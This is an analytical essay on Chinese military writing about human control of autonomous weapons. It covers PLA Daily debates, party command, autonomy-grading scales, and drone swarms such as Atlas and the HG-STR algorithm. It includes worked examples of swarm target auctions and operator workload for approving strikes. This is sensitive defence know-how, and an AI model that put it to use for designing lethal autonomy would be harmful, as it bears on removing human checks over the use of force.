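Wu and Qiao argued in a 2020 *PLA Daily* article on the "ethical black hole" of intelligentized warfare, which Metcalf also translates, that smart weapons make it harder to hold people responsible. One can blame a traditional weapon's operator, they wrote, but a smart weapon can fail through a design flaw, a program defect or an operating error. Responsibility is then spread so widely among designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors that it is difficult to assign after the war.

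Suppose an automatic air-defence battery shoots down an airliner, killing 200 people. The engineers had trained it on too few airliner tracks, an official had accepted it after easy tests, the commander had switched it to automatic because of a raid warning, and the operator had eight other tracks on the screen. Each of these actions was ordinary, but together they caused the deaths. If the PLA had required the operator to press a button before it fired, a court would have someone to convict. But the operator would have seen the same wrong label and had only a few seconds to doubt it, so the battery would probably still have shot down the airliner. Keeping a person in the loop therefore solves the problem of responsibility only if that person has enough time and information to decide differently.

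Zhang and Yang of NUDT found the same gap in responsibility in 2021. According to Metcalf, they concluded that "the current optimal weapon system is a combination of humans and machines", because it keeps the safety and stability of human judgement and the advantages of automation. The word "current" leaves open the possibility that a different system will be best later.

The argument that people should stay in control because of their judgement can easily turn into one about effectiveness and the order of work. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms"), published in *PLA Daily* on 1 October 2026, argues that a technical lead does not become combat power by itself, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command. Tanks fit this well, because in 1940 France had plenty of them but Germany organized them better. This is a good argument for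 having officers write the rules before engineers write the software, but it gives no reason to limit the algorithm once the rules exist.

The PLA Daily essay of 3 December goes further, arguing that the deeper answer to the challenge of algorithms is to reaffirm and strengthen the irreplaceable part that human wisdom plays in war decisions. Its list of human strengths runs from understanding complex situations, a skill that a machine could become better at, to bearing final responsibility. Bearing responsibility is a position that a person holds in relation to courts, superiors and victims, and no amount of computing power would put a program in that position.

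*The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) discussed the limits of AI in *People's Navy*, the navy's newspaper, as part of a series that explained intelligent warfare to naval personnel. The subject therefore also reaches people who will operate the equipment, though a newspaper series does not set operating rules.

If the technology improves, the claim that people judge better will weaken in one field after another, probably starting with fast and repetitive decisions. The claim that only people can be responsible may hold indefinitely, but it requires less human control than many of these writers suggest. An army can hold a commander answerable for switching on a battery and for the limits set on it, without requiring anyone to approve each launch. So responsibility can be compatible with a human on the loop, or even out of it for a particular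 shot, if the commander could reasonably foresee what the weapon would do. The defence ministry's spokesman Jiang Bin sounded stricter in March 2026, when he criticized the United States for giving algorithms power over life and death.

### The Party's command of the army

The PLA answers to the party, and under the "CMC chairman responsibility system" (军委主席负责制) final authority over military affairs belongs to Xi personally. *PLA Daily* repeated the principle in an editorial on 22 October 2026, the 90th anniversary of the Long March. According to the Taiwanese news report *中共「長征」90周年 大陸軍媒：確保部隊堅決聽從習主席指揮* (UDN), the editorial calls on the army to uphold the party's absolute leadership and ensure that troops obey the Party centre, the CMC and Xi. It also calls for faster development of advanced combat power.

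Ren Long, who heads a department at the National Defense University's political college, wrote in the newspaper that February that obedience to the party, the CMC and Xi is the army's highest political rule. He added that an officer's other abilities, however strong, can't be relied on without political ability. He was writing during a purge that had brought down two of the most senior generals, CMC vice chairman Zhang Youxia and Joint Staff Department chief Liu Zhenli, on 24 January 2026. A front-page editorial the next day accused them of trampling on the chairman responsibility system, the Hong Kong news agency ET Net reported.

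None of these passages is about AI, but Metcalf connects them to it in his review. He describes the PLA's main ethical problem with AI as "squaring the circle" because the PLA wants the advantages of autonomous systems but must also give the party the absolute control it demands. At some point, the operator of an autonomous weapon gives up control to the software, and Metcalf writes that current PLA doctrine does not accept this. Most armies would treat this as a question of law or safety, but he argues that the PLA treats it as one of military ethics, because the party defines military ethics politically and regards obedience as its core.

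The argument is plausible, but Metcalf's evidence for it is indirect. He found no public PLA policy on AI ethics, so it is hard to know what current doctrine accepts. He also reports that none of the AI ethics texts he discusses mentions the party. He thinks PLA authors take the party's role for granted, and he advises foreign readers to look for what the texts imply, because researchers often express Chinese concerns by summarizing Western scholars. Zhang and Yang's NUDT article, for example, cites only publications from outside China. But PLA authors may have left out the party simply because they were thinking about law and engineering. The texts can't test Metcalf's theory if both mentioning the party and omitting it count as support.

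Later work gives Metcalf some support. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, examined official, military and academic sources and named three principles that define the Chinese debate:

- **Sovereignty over universal ethics.** Ethical standards belong to states and their own traditions, so no single code binds everyone.
- **Party-led human control.** People must control military AI, and the party must lead those people.
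- **Strategic ambiguity.** Chinese actors keep their positions vague enough to cooperate internationally without limiting their own security options.

They may have found the party at the centre of the subject because they included official documents, whereas Metcalf found little trace of it in specialist writing on AI ethics. They see a real debate in China and reject the idea that Chinese actors dismiss ethics. Their label for the ambiguity is open to question, because secrecy and disagreement among officers can make texts vague without any strategy behind them, and *PLA Daily* has printed plenty of disagreement.

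Party control may also be easier to reconcile with autonomous weapons than Metcalf suggests. The party controls the army by choosing the officers, setting the aims, placing political officers in the units and punishing disobedience. It has never approved each shot that a soldier fires. A missile battery that fires by itself within limits approved by the CMC doesn't challenge any of that. Party control is much harder to reconcile with systems that set their own aims, keep learning during combat until nobody can predict them, or let a junior officer start something that Xi can't stop.

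*善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* ("Getting combat power out of flexible command"), an essay in PLA Daily on 18 October 2026, shows how an officer can ask for delegation within these limits. It calls for more resilient headquarters, more flexible groupings of forces and quicker command procedures, and proposes "dynamic authorization" (动态授权) as one of the mechanisms, all "on the premise of" (前提下) centralized, unified command. This may mean giving authority to subordinate commanders, to machines or to both. The wording alone doesn't show whether the premise is a sincere condition or a phrase that makes a request for delegation safe to print.

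Suppose a headquarters lets an island garrison run its air defences automatically from midnight until six. At three, the enemy cuts the cable and jams the radio. If the authorization lapses when the link fails, the garrison loses its automatic defences just as the attack begins. If it lasts until six, nobody in Beijing can withdraw it for three hours, even if the leadership agrees to a ceasefire at four. The essayist also asked for mechanisms to survive damage and recover, which could shorten the loss of contact. But delegation is most useful when headquarters can't be reached, and unified command then depends entirely on instructions headquarters gave earlier.

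This reason would change if machines became more predictable. That would make the party's control easier, and leaders might come to see machines as safer subordinates than generals. Software can't build a faction or take a bribe, which could appeal to a leader who doubts his officers after the fall of Zhang and Liu. But the general reluctance to delegate that Kania described could still keep leaders from giving machines more authority, especially if they feared that an enemy might seize control of the software.

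In either case, the party's control protects the party. A strike on a crowded station would be fully consistent with that control if the CMC ordered it and every officer obeyed. A human in the chain helps the people at the station partly because that person might refuse. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. A military court sent him to prison, and by Ren Long's standard his human judgement was the failure.

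## How do Chinese texts grade the autonomy of unmanned systems?

Engineers who design drones mostly ask how much a machine can do without help, and they grade this on numbered scales. Most of these scales are American or adapt American ones. They measure skills such as navigation, replanning and teamwork, so a high grade doesn't show whether a person still has to approve a strike. Officers who write about human control focus on whether a person should. No published scale is known to bind the PLA.

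### The American originals

*Evaluation methods for the autonomy of unmanned systems* (Wang and Liu, 2012), a review from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' robotics institute in Shenyang, lists the US Air Force Research Laboratory's ten autonomous control levels (ACL): (1) remote guidance, (2) real-time diagnosis of the aircraft's own faults, (3) adaptation to failures and flight conditions, (4) route replanning, (5) group coordination, (6) group tactical replanning, (7) group tactical goals, (8) distributed control, (9) group strategic goals and (10) fully autonomous swarms. Levels 5 to 10 describe groups, so a lone drone cannot score above 4.

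The other main source is ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a working group on it in 2003 and published the models in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007). ALFUS grades a system on three axes: the difficulty of its mission, the difficulty of its environment, and how little it depends on people.

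According to Wang and Liu, NASA found the ACL too numerous and too specific for its high-altitude research aircraft and cut them to six. Levels 0 to 4 are defined by the share of the work that people do, which is 100, 80, 50, 20 and under 5 per cent respectively. At level 5, several aircraft cooperate.

### What Chinese engineers changed

Articles in Chinese aviation journals confirm that engineers in China adapted the American levels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2011), in *无人机自主控制等级及其系统结构研究* ("Autonomous control levels and system structure of UAVs"), wanted a scale to measure the progress of Chinese drones. The team, from Beihang University and the state aircraft maker AVIC, argued that a drone's level should match the intelligent behaviour of the pilot it replaces. They therefore dropped level 8, distributed control, which they did not count as an intelligent activity. They also renamed the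 levels after their military uses. Wang and Liu describe the result as a nine-level scale.

Yang and Zhang had reworked ALFUS two years earlier. According to Wang and Liu, Yang and Zhang's version graded changes in the environment, task completion, the system's stability and human-computer interaction, then used fuzzy logic, which allows partial membership of a category, to turn these grades into an autonomy level. Wang and Liu still called Chinese work on the subject "in its infancy" because most of it introduced and followed foreign research.

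A later paper from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, *无人机系统自主安全* ("Autonomous safety of UAV systems"; Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2023), criticized ALFUS research for putting autonomy first and taking safety for granted. Pan and colleagues wanted engineers to add safety constraints to the existing levels. A drone that can replan its route would score well on the existing scales even if a false satellite signal could make it crash.

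### One scale in full

Pan and colleagues present the ALFUS autonomy levels in Chinese and list the human's task at each band of levels. Their table does not give the human's position relative to the loop, so the last column below is inferred from the human's task.

| Level | Mission | Surroundings | Human's task | Human's share of the time | Loop position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The most adaptive team missions, planned entirely in real time, with human-level intelligence | The most changeable, risky and uncertain | Almost none | Near zero | Out |
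| 7–9 | Highly adaptive team missions, planned largely in real time | Complex, changeable and hostile, with high risk | Sets strategic goals and receives reports from the machine | 6–35% | On, if the person can still intervene |
| 4–6 | Limited adaptation and limited real-time planning | Changeable but simple, with medium risk | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals | 36–65% | In |
| 1–3 | Tasks and skills of single subsystems | Static and simple, with low risk | Decides and supplies waypoints | 66–95% | In |
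| 0 | Simple tasks | Static and simple | Operates the machine remotely | Not given | In |

Levels 7 to 9 are the hardest to classify, because the machine only "informs" people. An operator has a chance to stop a shot if the message arrives ten seconds before it, but is out of the loop for that shot if the message arrives afterwards.

The table also uses the phrase 人在回路 ("human in the loop") in its own way, as the heading for the percentage of time a human is involved. "Human in the loop, 10 per cent" therefore means that someone is busy with the drone for a tenth of the mission, though a reader could easily take it to mean that a human approves every tenth shot.

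### Grading one drone

On a hypothetical four-hour mission, the same radar-hunting drone steers around threats and ranks the radars unsupervised. Its operator spends 20 minutes setting search areas and checking the fuel and the radio link, and another 30 seconds confirming each of the drone's two attacks on radars.

The drone does only limited real-time planning, so it scores about 5 on the mission axis. Its surroundings are hostile and change quickly, so 8 is a reasonable score for environment. The operator works for 21 of the 240 minutes, or 8.8 per cent, which corresponds to a 9 if the 6–35 per cent band is divided evenly among its three levels. The average is (5 + 8 + 9) ÷ 3 = 7.3.

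A full ALFUS assessment would split the mission into subtasks, grade each one and combine the grades upwards. Wang and Liu point out that engineers have no agreed way to measure each axis or set the weights, and could take the average, maximum or minimum. This drone gets 7 by the average, 9 by the maximum and 5 by the minimum. In the table, a person approves decisions at 5, while the machine only reports at 7 and 9, so the human role assigned to the same drone depends on the method chosen.

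Wang and Liu also reproduce a scale by the American engineer Thomas Sheridan that grades how a computer and a person share a decision. It fits the firing step well, so it suits a case in which the army changes only the rule for firing.

| Rule for firing | Operator's time | ALFUS average | Sheridan level for firing | Loop position for firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone fires only after the operator confirms | 21 min (8.8%) | 7.3 | 5 | In |
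| The drone fires unless the operator objects within 10 seconds | 20 min 20 s (8.5%) | 7.3 | 6 | On |
| The drone fires and then reports | 20 min (8.3%) | 7.3 | 7 | Out |

The drone's ALFUS grade stays the same while the decision to kill the radar crew passes from a person to a machine.

### Ability and authority

ALFUS does not capture the change because it measures the drone's ability, whereas human control depends on who has the authority to use force. An army can deny a very capable drone any authority to fire and give a crude one wide authority. An operator might steer a cheap loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to hit, for 25 of its 30 minutes in the air. That is 83 per cent of the time, which puts it between 1 and 3 on the human axis, yet nobody approves the attack if its seeker then guides it into the first radar that switches on.

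Chinese engineers sometimes conflate a system's autonomy level with its permission to attack. Wang and Liu write that systems below ACL 3 work by remote control and that systems above it begin to fight, for instance by firing weapons. But none of the ten level names mentions weapons, and remotely piloted drones have fired missiles for years. A drone's level affects how well it could find and attack a target alone, but its owner decides whether to let it do so.

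The engineers' definitions also count human involvement against a system. Wang and Liu define autonomy as completing a mission successfully and efficiently "while minimizing human involvement", and Pan and colleagues want drones to need little or no human intervention. By these definitions, a human approval step can only lower a system's grade or leave it unchanged. Companies that want to advertise a higher level therefore have a small incentive to remove the step that many officers in *PLA Daily* insist on.

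Sheridan's scale avoids this problem because it grades control over the decision itself. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, at 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at 10 the computer ignores the person. Wang and Liu thought that engineers could not apply the scale directly to unmanned systems because it covers only one aspect of performance. That objection is fair for an engineer comparing aircraft, but the scale covers the aspect that matters most to a lawyer or a commander.

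The nearest Chinese equivalent is the scale in the December 2020 *PLA Daily* essay. It grades authority but goes straight from human authorization to full autonomy, with no separate level for a person who supervises and can veto.

### Where the scales disagree

The radar-hunting drone would score 7 out of 10 on the ALFUS average. It would score 4 out of 10 on the American ACL, because it flies alone and replans its own route, and 3 or 4 out of 5 on NASA's scale, because its operator does 5 to 20 per cent of the work. The description "a level 7 drone" therefore means little unless the writer names the scale.

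Some of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. The ACL and NASA scales rank cooperation above individual skill, so a formation of simple drones that keep their distance from each other can outrank a lone aircraft that finds its own way through heavy defences, even if a person approves every strike the formation makes.

Wang and Liu rejected grading autonomy with a single number. Their "cobweb" model gives each key technology its own axis, graded from 1 to 9 by maturity. In their invented example, a drone scores 3 for navigation, 2 for reconnaissance, 2 for attack, 3 for collaboration and 1 for interaction. This profile is more useful than the average of 2.2 because it shows which part is weak. It still leaves out authority, since a 9 for attack would mean that the attack technology is proven, regardless of who gives the order. The model also seems to reverse ALFUS on interaction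 with people. Better interaction technology raises the score, while ALFUS gives a lower score to a machine that needs more interaction.

A standard from September 2025 grades groups of machines and has no place for a lone drone. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (2025), in *无人系统协同感知、决策与控制 效能评估* ("Effectiveness evaluation" of unmanned systems that sense, decide and act together), sets three grades on a scale from 0 to 1:

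- **Simple intelligence** (简单智能), up to 0.35: several machines do one simple task, keep formation and avoid each other.
- **Group collaboration** (群体协作), from 0.35 to 0.75: they recognize stationary targets, divide up tasks and reorganize after losses.
- **Swarm intelligence** (群体智能), from 0.75: they recognize moving targets, judge an opponent's intentions in real time and replan in a fast, contested fight.

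Evaluators measure, for example, the share of targets detected, the time needed to replan and how well the swarm recovers its network after an attack. They combine these measures into a score, using weights that depend partly on how much the tested systems differ from one another. The same swarm could therefore score differently depending on which other systems are tested with it.

The standard does not measure who authorizes force, but it does cover judgements that could lead to force, such as rating an enemy's threat level and telling an attack from a feint. For threat ratings, the drafters give 0.8 as an example of the minimum accuracy that industry standards require before a system is used in real combat. A swarm that just meets this minimum gets one in five threat ratings wrong, and the standard does not require a person to check them.

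### Does any scale bind the PLA?

No PLA unit is known to use the institute's document. It is a "group standard" (团体标准), which a professional society issues and organizations adopt voluntarily. The listed drafters are universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies including the drone maker Ziyan. None is a PLA unit.

China's national drone standards mostly concern civil aircraft. *Classification and grading for civil unmanned aircraft system* (2018), a recommended standard proposed by AVIC, sorts drones by features such as control method, navigation, height and endurance, and its headings include no autonomy scale. *Flight test requirements for autonomous capability* (2024) covers tests of larger civil fixed-wing drones. The mandatory standard, GB 42590, sets safety requirements. *Research on the Standardization Development of Civil Drones* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues,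 2024) analyses them in detail. The final draft of ISO's *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)* sets six levels by how people and machines divide their roles, but only for flight control in civil drones.

Binding Chinese rules sort drones by performance and flights by risk. *无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例* (interim regulations on drone flight; State Council and Central Military Commission [CMC], 2023) divides drones into micro, light, small, medium and large, and does not grade autonomy. Xi signed the order as CMC chairman, so it has the backing of the military's top command. *民用无人驾驶航空器运行安全管理规则* (safety rules for civil drone operations; Ministry of Transport, 2024) divides flights into open, specific and certified operations.

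Six Chinese-language web searches on autonomy levels and national standards turned up no scale that binds the PLA. The searches did not name the military's own standards series, GJB (国家军用标准), or cover the levels that manufacturers claim for their products. A binding scale could exist in the GJB series or in a document that the CMC keeps secret. A national defence laboratory fund supported the research by Chen's team, and a national security programme supported Wang and Liu's. This funding shows official interest in the research, but not that the PLA has adopted it.

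Chinese combat aircraft designers apparently still considered the grading of autonomy unsettled in 2024. Liu, Dou and Wang (2024), in *无人机自主性评估架构发展综述* ("The development of frameworks for evaluating UAV autonomy"), reviewed foreign scales for the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute. They recommended building a framework for China's future autonomous air combat that covers each phase of a fight and the viewpoints of both engineers and combatants. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Deptula, Penny and Olsen, 2022), an American article that Taiwan's defence ministry translated, had used the same two viewpoints to propose five levels of autonomy to the US Air Force. Including the combatants' viewpoint could lead a Chinese scale to cover what a drone is authorised to do, because a pilot needs to know whether the drone alongside will wait for permission to fire.

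## What is left for people to do in a drone swarm?

In the swarms (蜂群, also 集群) that Chinese officers and engineers describe, a person chooses where the drones go, what they may attack and how long they have, and can try to call them back. The drones decide the rest among themselves, including which drone attacks which target. Whether a person also approves each attack depends on the system and the rules for using it, and public accounts of Chinese swarms mostly leave this out.

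### One operator, many drones

The PLA's interest in swarms came partly from the weakness of large drones. Luo Hailong, Wu Jian and Wang Xin of PLA Unit 66133 wrote in *无人机蜂群作战的几点思考* ("Some thoughts on drone swarm warfare", 2019) that better early warning and air defences had made it harder for big, expensive drones to get through and survive. They defined swarm warfare as quickly sending large numbers of cheap micro or small drones into an area to carry out various tasks and attack together.

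Nobody can steer a swarm of 96 drones by hand, because 4,560 pairs of them could collide. The operator therefore gives the swarm a task and some limits, and software on the drones does the flying. In a hypothetical mission, an operator marks a box of 10 by 10 kilometres on a map, allows attacks on radars and command vehicles, and gives the swarm 40 minutes. The drones exchange positions and speeds, and each adjusts its course to avoid its neighbours. They split the box into strips, search them and share what they find.

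The drones then divide the targets. One common method is an auction, in which each drone works out how long it would need to reach each target and sends that time to the others as its bid.

| | Radar | Command vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 min | 3 min |
| Drone B | 3 min | 7 min |
| Drone C | 6 min | 5 min |

If the drones assign the pairing with the shortest time first, A takes the radar and C takes the vehicle, which it reaches after 5 minutes. If they compare every combination, B takes the radar and A takes the vehicle, and both arrive after 3 minutes. Three drones and two targets give only six combinations, but the number grows very fast with the size of the swarm, so engineers look for methods that find a good answer without checking every one.

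The auction runs without a person, though its result may matter to people. The bids are measured in minutes, so a clinic beside the command vehicle affects the outcome only if somebody has included it in the calculation.

Jamming makes the division of tasks less reliable. If C loses contact just after the auction, its latest information is that A was heading for the vehicle. If the enemy then shoots A down, C still leaves the vehicle alone and no drone attacks it. C's information about the enemy also goes out of date. A vehicle that drives at 40 kilometres an hour and was last seen three minutes ago can be anywhere within 2 kilometres of that spot, an area of more than 12 square kilometres.

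Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2025) review interference in drone swarms and list other problems, including conflicting sensor data, weather and terrain. They write that swarms operate in autonomous or semi-autonomous modes, and that the combined effects of these problems limit their use where reliability has to be high.

The swarm's design also affects how easily a person can stop it. *Overview of the Development of Distributed Cross-Domain Collaborative Unmanned Operations Technology*, by Wei, He and colleagues, describes uncrewed combat systems as changing from centralized platforms into distributed networks of nodes. Wei belongs to a PLA unit in Beijing, and the other three work at an engineering institute and a laboratory in Shanghai. Because a distributed network has no centre, it survives the loss of any one vehicle, but an officer also has no single place from which to be sure of switching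 it off.

### A swarm on state television

On 25 March 2026 China Central Television showed Atlas (阿特拉斯), a drone swarm system from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). It has a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. ZDNet Korea's *"한 사람이 드론 100대 조종"…中 드론 군집 기술 어디까지* reports that a launcher carries 48 fixed-wing drones and a command vehicle controls up to 96, so a full swarm needs two launchers. One technician controls all 96. The Hong Kong journalist 吳 reports in *有片｜「阿特拉斯」無人機蜂群作戰系統首亮相 單人可操控96架* that the launcher launches one every three seconds to keep the drones apart in the air. The crew can change the launch order, for example by sending reconnaissance drones first, then jammers, then attackers.

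For the test, the technicians set up three similar-looking targets, one of which represented a command vehicle. 吳 writes that the swarm's main task was to strike the command vehicle. In the Taiwanese account, 中天新聞網's *央視介紹國產「阿特拉斯」無人機蜂群 可一人控96架作戰*, the system scouted the area, picked out the command vehicle by itself, opened its launcher and hit the target. The two accounts are consistent if people decided that the swarm should attack a command vehicle and the software decided which object was one. Neither mentions an operator confirming the choice after the system identified the target and before it launched.

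The test is also weak evidence that the software recognizes targets well. Random guessing among three objects would be right three times in a row about once in 27 attempts. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* points out that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-connected experts, and that nobody has verified it independently.

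In the programme, Zhang Wei of CETC's intelligent technology institute said that the members of a drone swarm can interact without communications, navigate without satellites, and achieve "large-scale full autonomy" (大规模全自主). With full autonomy, many drones of different types would team up, even across domains, and "have the final say themselves" (自己说了算). Taken alone, the phrase contradicts many *PLA Daily* essays that reserve the final decision for the commander. But Zhang was speaking as an engineer about how drones coordinate, and he works for the company that makes the system.

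CETC made more modest claims six months later, in a text by the same institute that Liang (2026) summarizes in the Global Times article *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. The institute rates swarms of identical drones as mature and says mixed swarms will gradually become viable after further breakthroughs in algorithms, coordination and networking. The remaining challenges include resilience across domains under heavy jamming, small targets against a cluttered background, and joint use by several services. The institute also complained of redundant projects and hype, and warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. Zhang's full autonomy with mixed types of drones is therefore best read as an aim.

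Researchers at NUDT have made a larger claim, that one operator can control up to 200 drones. The Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, which took the claim from Tom's Hardware, which took it from the *South China Morning Post*, worded it more weakly, saying that the swarm may need fewer operators and that the number of drones can reach 200. These drones fly from Swarm I, an earlier launcher that also carries 48, so 200 would take five vehicles. NUDT's Xiang Xiaojia said that every drone carries an algorithm and that the drones negotiate with one another. They can reportedly keep working after they lose their operator.

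In that last situation, "one operator for 200 drones" becomes no operator for 200 drones. The number of drones per operator is a poor measure of human control because it rises as the software takes over more decisions. A person who could only press "start" could in principle operate any number of drones.

Army units have shown a more traditional form of human control. In footage that Xinhua released on 31 July 2026, an army drone group met an unidentified uncrewed speedboat off the south-east coast. Remote operators steered a drone, locked on to the boat and fired a missile. In an August exercise on the northern border, reported by *Science and Technology Daily*, several drones dived on obstacles at a commander's order, and others laid smoke to blind the defenders before the infantry advanced. The newspaper's headline uses the word "swarm", but the drones could have done everything in its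 short account without coordinating by themselves. The drones that dropped explosives were also targeting obstacles, and attacks on obstacles are much easier to delegate than attacks on people.

### An algorithm for drones that lose contact

Some research focuses on what a swarm does after contact breaks. *面向局部观测与通信受限下的察打一体自主决策方法* (Zhang Dong, Fu Jinbo, Wang Mengyang and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm called HG-STR, short for "heterogeneous graph spatio-temporal reasoning". The team comes from Northwestern Polytechnical University and Xidian University, both in Xi'an.

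Each drone builds a graph, a set of points joined by lines, with itself at the centre and other drones, targets and unsearched areas as the other points. Older algorithms often treat all of these as the same kind of data. HG-STR labels them by type, so the network can learn to distinguish a nearby target from a nearby friendly drone. A second component selects the most useful messages when the drones can exchange only a few.

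Each drone also has a memory, a small network called a gated recurrent unit, which learns what to keep or discard at each step. According to World Journal's *中無人機精進「團滅」敵方 6.6毫秒決策、殺傷率100%*, this memory holds the last known positions of friendly drones and enemy targets. The drone then decides in layers: first whether to search or strike, then which target to attack, then how many munitions to use.

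The results come from simulation:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mission success | 96% |
| Mission success with very short radio range | 94% |
| Targets destroyed | 100% |
| Time for one decision | about 6.6 milliseconds |
| Gain in completed missions over rule-based methods | 37.14% |

The 37.14 per cent gain is probably relative. Ninety-six is 37.14 per cent more than 70, so the rule-based method most likely completed 70 per cent of its missions. The press accounts don't explain how the drones could destroy every target and yet fail in 4 per cent of missions. A mission may count as failed when the drones run out of time or fuel.

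Decision speed matters because a drone keeps flying while the decision is computed. HK01's *中國開發出無人機蜂群作戰｢團滅｣算法 6.6毫秒決策殺傷率達100%* quotes Zhang Dong as saying that older methods take several seconds, during which a drone flies nearly 600 metres blind. If it covers the 600 metres in five seconds, it flies less than a metre in 6.6 milliseconds.

The 100 per cent kill rate shows much less about human control than it seems to, because in HK01's description the algorithm receives every object with its true label. Telling an enemy launcher from a farm lorry is a separate problem, and on a battlefield a 100 per cent kill rate would include every lorry that the sensors had mislabelled as a launcher. The team says that it still has to move from laboratory tests to practical use and make the system cope better with lost, late and corrupted messages.

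An unnamed Chinese defence expert, quoted by World Journal, expects such drones to work in heavily jammed areas under one last order, to search for and destroy all enemies. The expert adds that people still fly most drones remotely. Whoever gives such an order makes one decision for the whole operation, and the order does not cover what to do when a crew climbs out of its vehicle and surrenders.

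Liu Jinjie, Li Kuixian and colleagues (2026) at Harbin Engineering University use the same type of memory unit as HG-STR in simulated swarms that fight over radio frequencies. The unit helps each drone infer the wider situation and predict the opponent's moves. Neither abstract mentions an operator, which is normal for papers on algorithms, but somebody else would then have to design the operator's part.

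### Could one person approve every attack?

Atlas launches a drone every 3 seconds, so the last of 96 takes off 285 seconds after the first. If an operator needs 10 seconds to look at each drone's target and approve it, which is quick for such a decision, checking all 96 takes 16 minutes. The operator would have finished 28 checks when the last drone took off. Keeping pace would take four operators rather than the one the system now needs. With two launchers working at once, all 96 drones would be in the air after 141 seconds. For 200 drones launched one after another, the launch would take just under 10 minutes and the checks more than 33.

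Wang Yunfei, a Chinese military commentator quoted by ZDNet Korea, says that direct human control alone can't handle recognizing targets, dividing tasks and planning routes for a swarm. This looks like the argument from speed again. He is clearly right about tasks and routes. Recognition is different, because a person has to check targets, and there are fewer targets than drones.

Suppose that 36 of the 96 drones only scout or jam, and that the other 60 attack in threes.

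| What the operator checks | Checks | Time at 10 s each |
|---|---|---|
| Every drone | 96 | 960 s |
| Every attack drone | 60 | 600 s |
| Every target | 20 | 200 s |

Twenty checks would take less than the 285 seconds of the launch, and the operator has longer than that, because the checks only have to be finished before the drones attack. According to ITC.ua, Swarm-2's drones fly at up to 100 kilometres an hour and can stay in the air for more than an hour. If targets appear at scattered times over an hour, even 96 separate checks would take up only 27 per cent of the operator's time.

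The hard case is a saturation attack, in which drones arrive from many directions at once to overwhelm the defences. The operator has to approve all 20 targets before the attack, while the drones circle. If the defenders shoot down two drones a minute, the attacker loses about seven during the 200 seconds this takes, and some targets may drive away. But a commander with 96 cheap drones might reasonably accept the delay to avoid hitting the wrong vehicles, and could shorten it by having two people check the targets.

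An operator who only supervises can be slow to notice mistakes. At 2 seconds per drone, checking all 96 takes 192 seconds. A drone that makes a mistake just after it is checked can fly more than 5 kilometres before the operator's next look. The software can raise an alarm sooner, but only for mistakes that it recognizes.

By these numbers, people cannot approve every drone in a mass launch, but they could approve every target in many missions if their army chose to have them do so.

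### "Less dependence on orders from the rear"

In *关注无人精确毁伤作战* ("Focus on uncrewed precision destruction operations", *PLA Daily*, 29 October 2026), Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng favour a smaller role for headquarters. They describe a form of attack in which uncrewed platforms, as the main force, would find, strike and assess targets such as command centres, air-defence sites and the enemy's "war potential" (战争潜力). A web of many parallel links would replace the traditional kill chain, so that other units could fill in when the enemy destroys a unit or cuts a link.

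Wang and Yan want a "swarm brain" built on rules for local interaction, so that large numbers of cheap drones can organize themselves and adapt. They want the swarm to depend less on orders from the rear (降低后方指令依赖) and to be better able to judge, allocate and assault by itself (自主研判、分配、突击). They also want the drones to navigate by camera and terrain matching, so that they don't rely on outside navigation and communications.

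These are recommendations. The authors say the approach urgently needs exploring, and they give no sign that the PLA has such a swarm. "Less dependence" also implies that some dependence remains. Elsewhere they rely on an integrated command system and on planning software that assigns forces across domains, so some direction would still come from above. But they never say what a commander decides. The closest they come is wanting operations to be "controllable at the limit" (极限可控), and they don't say who controls what. Sheng, Liang and Song also want nodes to decide for themselves, but two weeks later, in the same newspaper, they asked for human review points.

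The list of targets makes the omission more serious. Software can be trained to home in on a radar's emissions, but "war potential" normally covers the industry and resources behind an army. Whether a particular fuel depot or factory is a lawful target depends on who uses it, what it contributes to the war and how many civilians are nearby, and a drone's camera can't see most of that.

Wang and Yan want commanders to treat drones as expendable and accept moderate losses to get through. This conflicts with their essay's advice on autonomy, because if drones are expendable, losing seven while a person checks 20 targets is a small loss. The case for acting without a check was stronger when a force had only a few expensive aircraft and couldn't risk losing them while it waited.

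A July 2026 essay, *打造步兵蜂群作战新范式* ("Building a new paradigm of infantry swarm operations"), applies much of the same vocabulary to infantry. It warns that linear advances, massed assaults and frontal attacks may no longer work. It proposes splitting the infantry into small elements that operate like a swarm, with individuals acting independently, coordinating as a group toward a common aim, and gathering or scattering as needed.

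The independent individuals in that picture are soldiers. Giving them more freedom from commanders in the rear moves decisions from a senior person to a junior one, and a squad leader who finds a family in the house marked as a target can call off the attack. The same freedom in Wang and Yan's swarm moves the decision into software. The human role in swarm tactics therefore depends on whether the members of the swarm are people or machines. Even the infantry swarm may not be purely human, since People's Daily Online files the essay under keywords that include attack drones and target allocation.

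The need for autonomy and the risk from it are both highest in cities. Ma Jiaping, Xiao Shuchen and Li Zhihui (2026), from air force and army academies, study how swarms could be used in urban assaults, where they say tight spaces, scattered forces and a crowded radio spectrum weaken traditional equipment. Buildings block the links through which an operator would approve a strike, and there are usually more civilians nearby than anywhere else.

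### What the operator can still decide

A person who approves no individual attack still has four ways to shape what a swarm does. Three of them come before the attack.

| Decision | What the swarm still chooses | If contact breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Where to search first and how to approach | Holds if the drones know where they are |
| Target type | Whether an object belongs to that type | Holds, including any mistakes |
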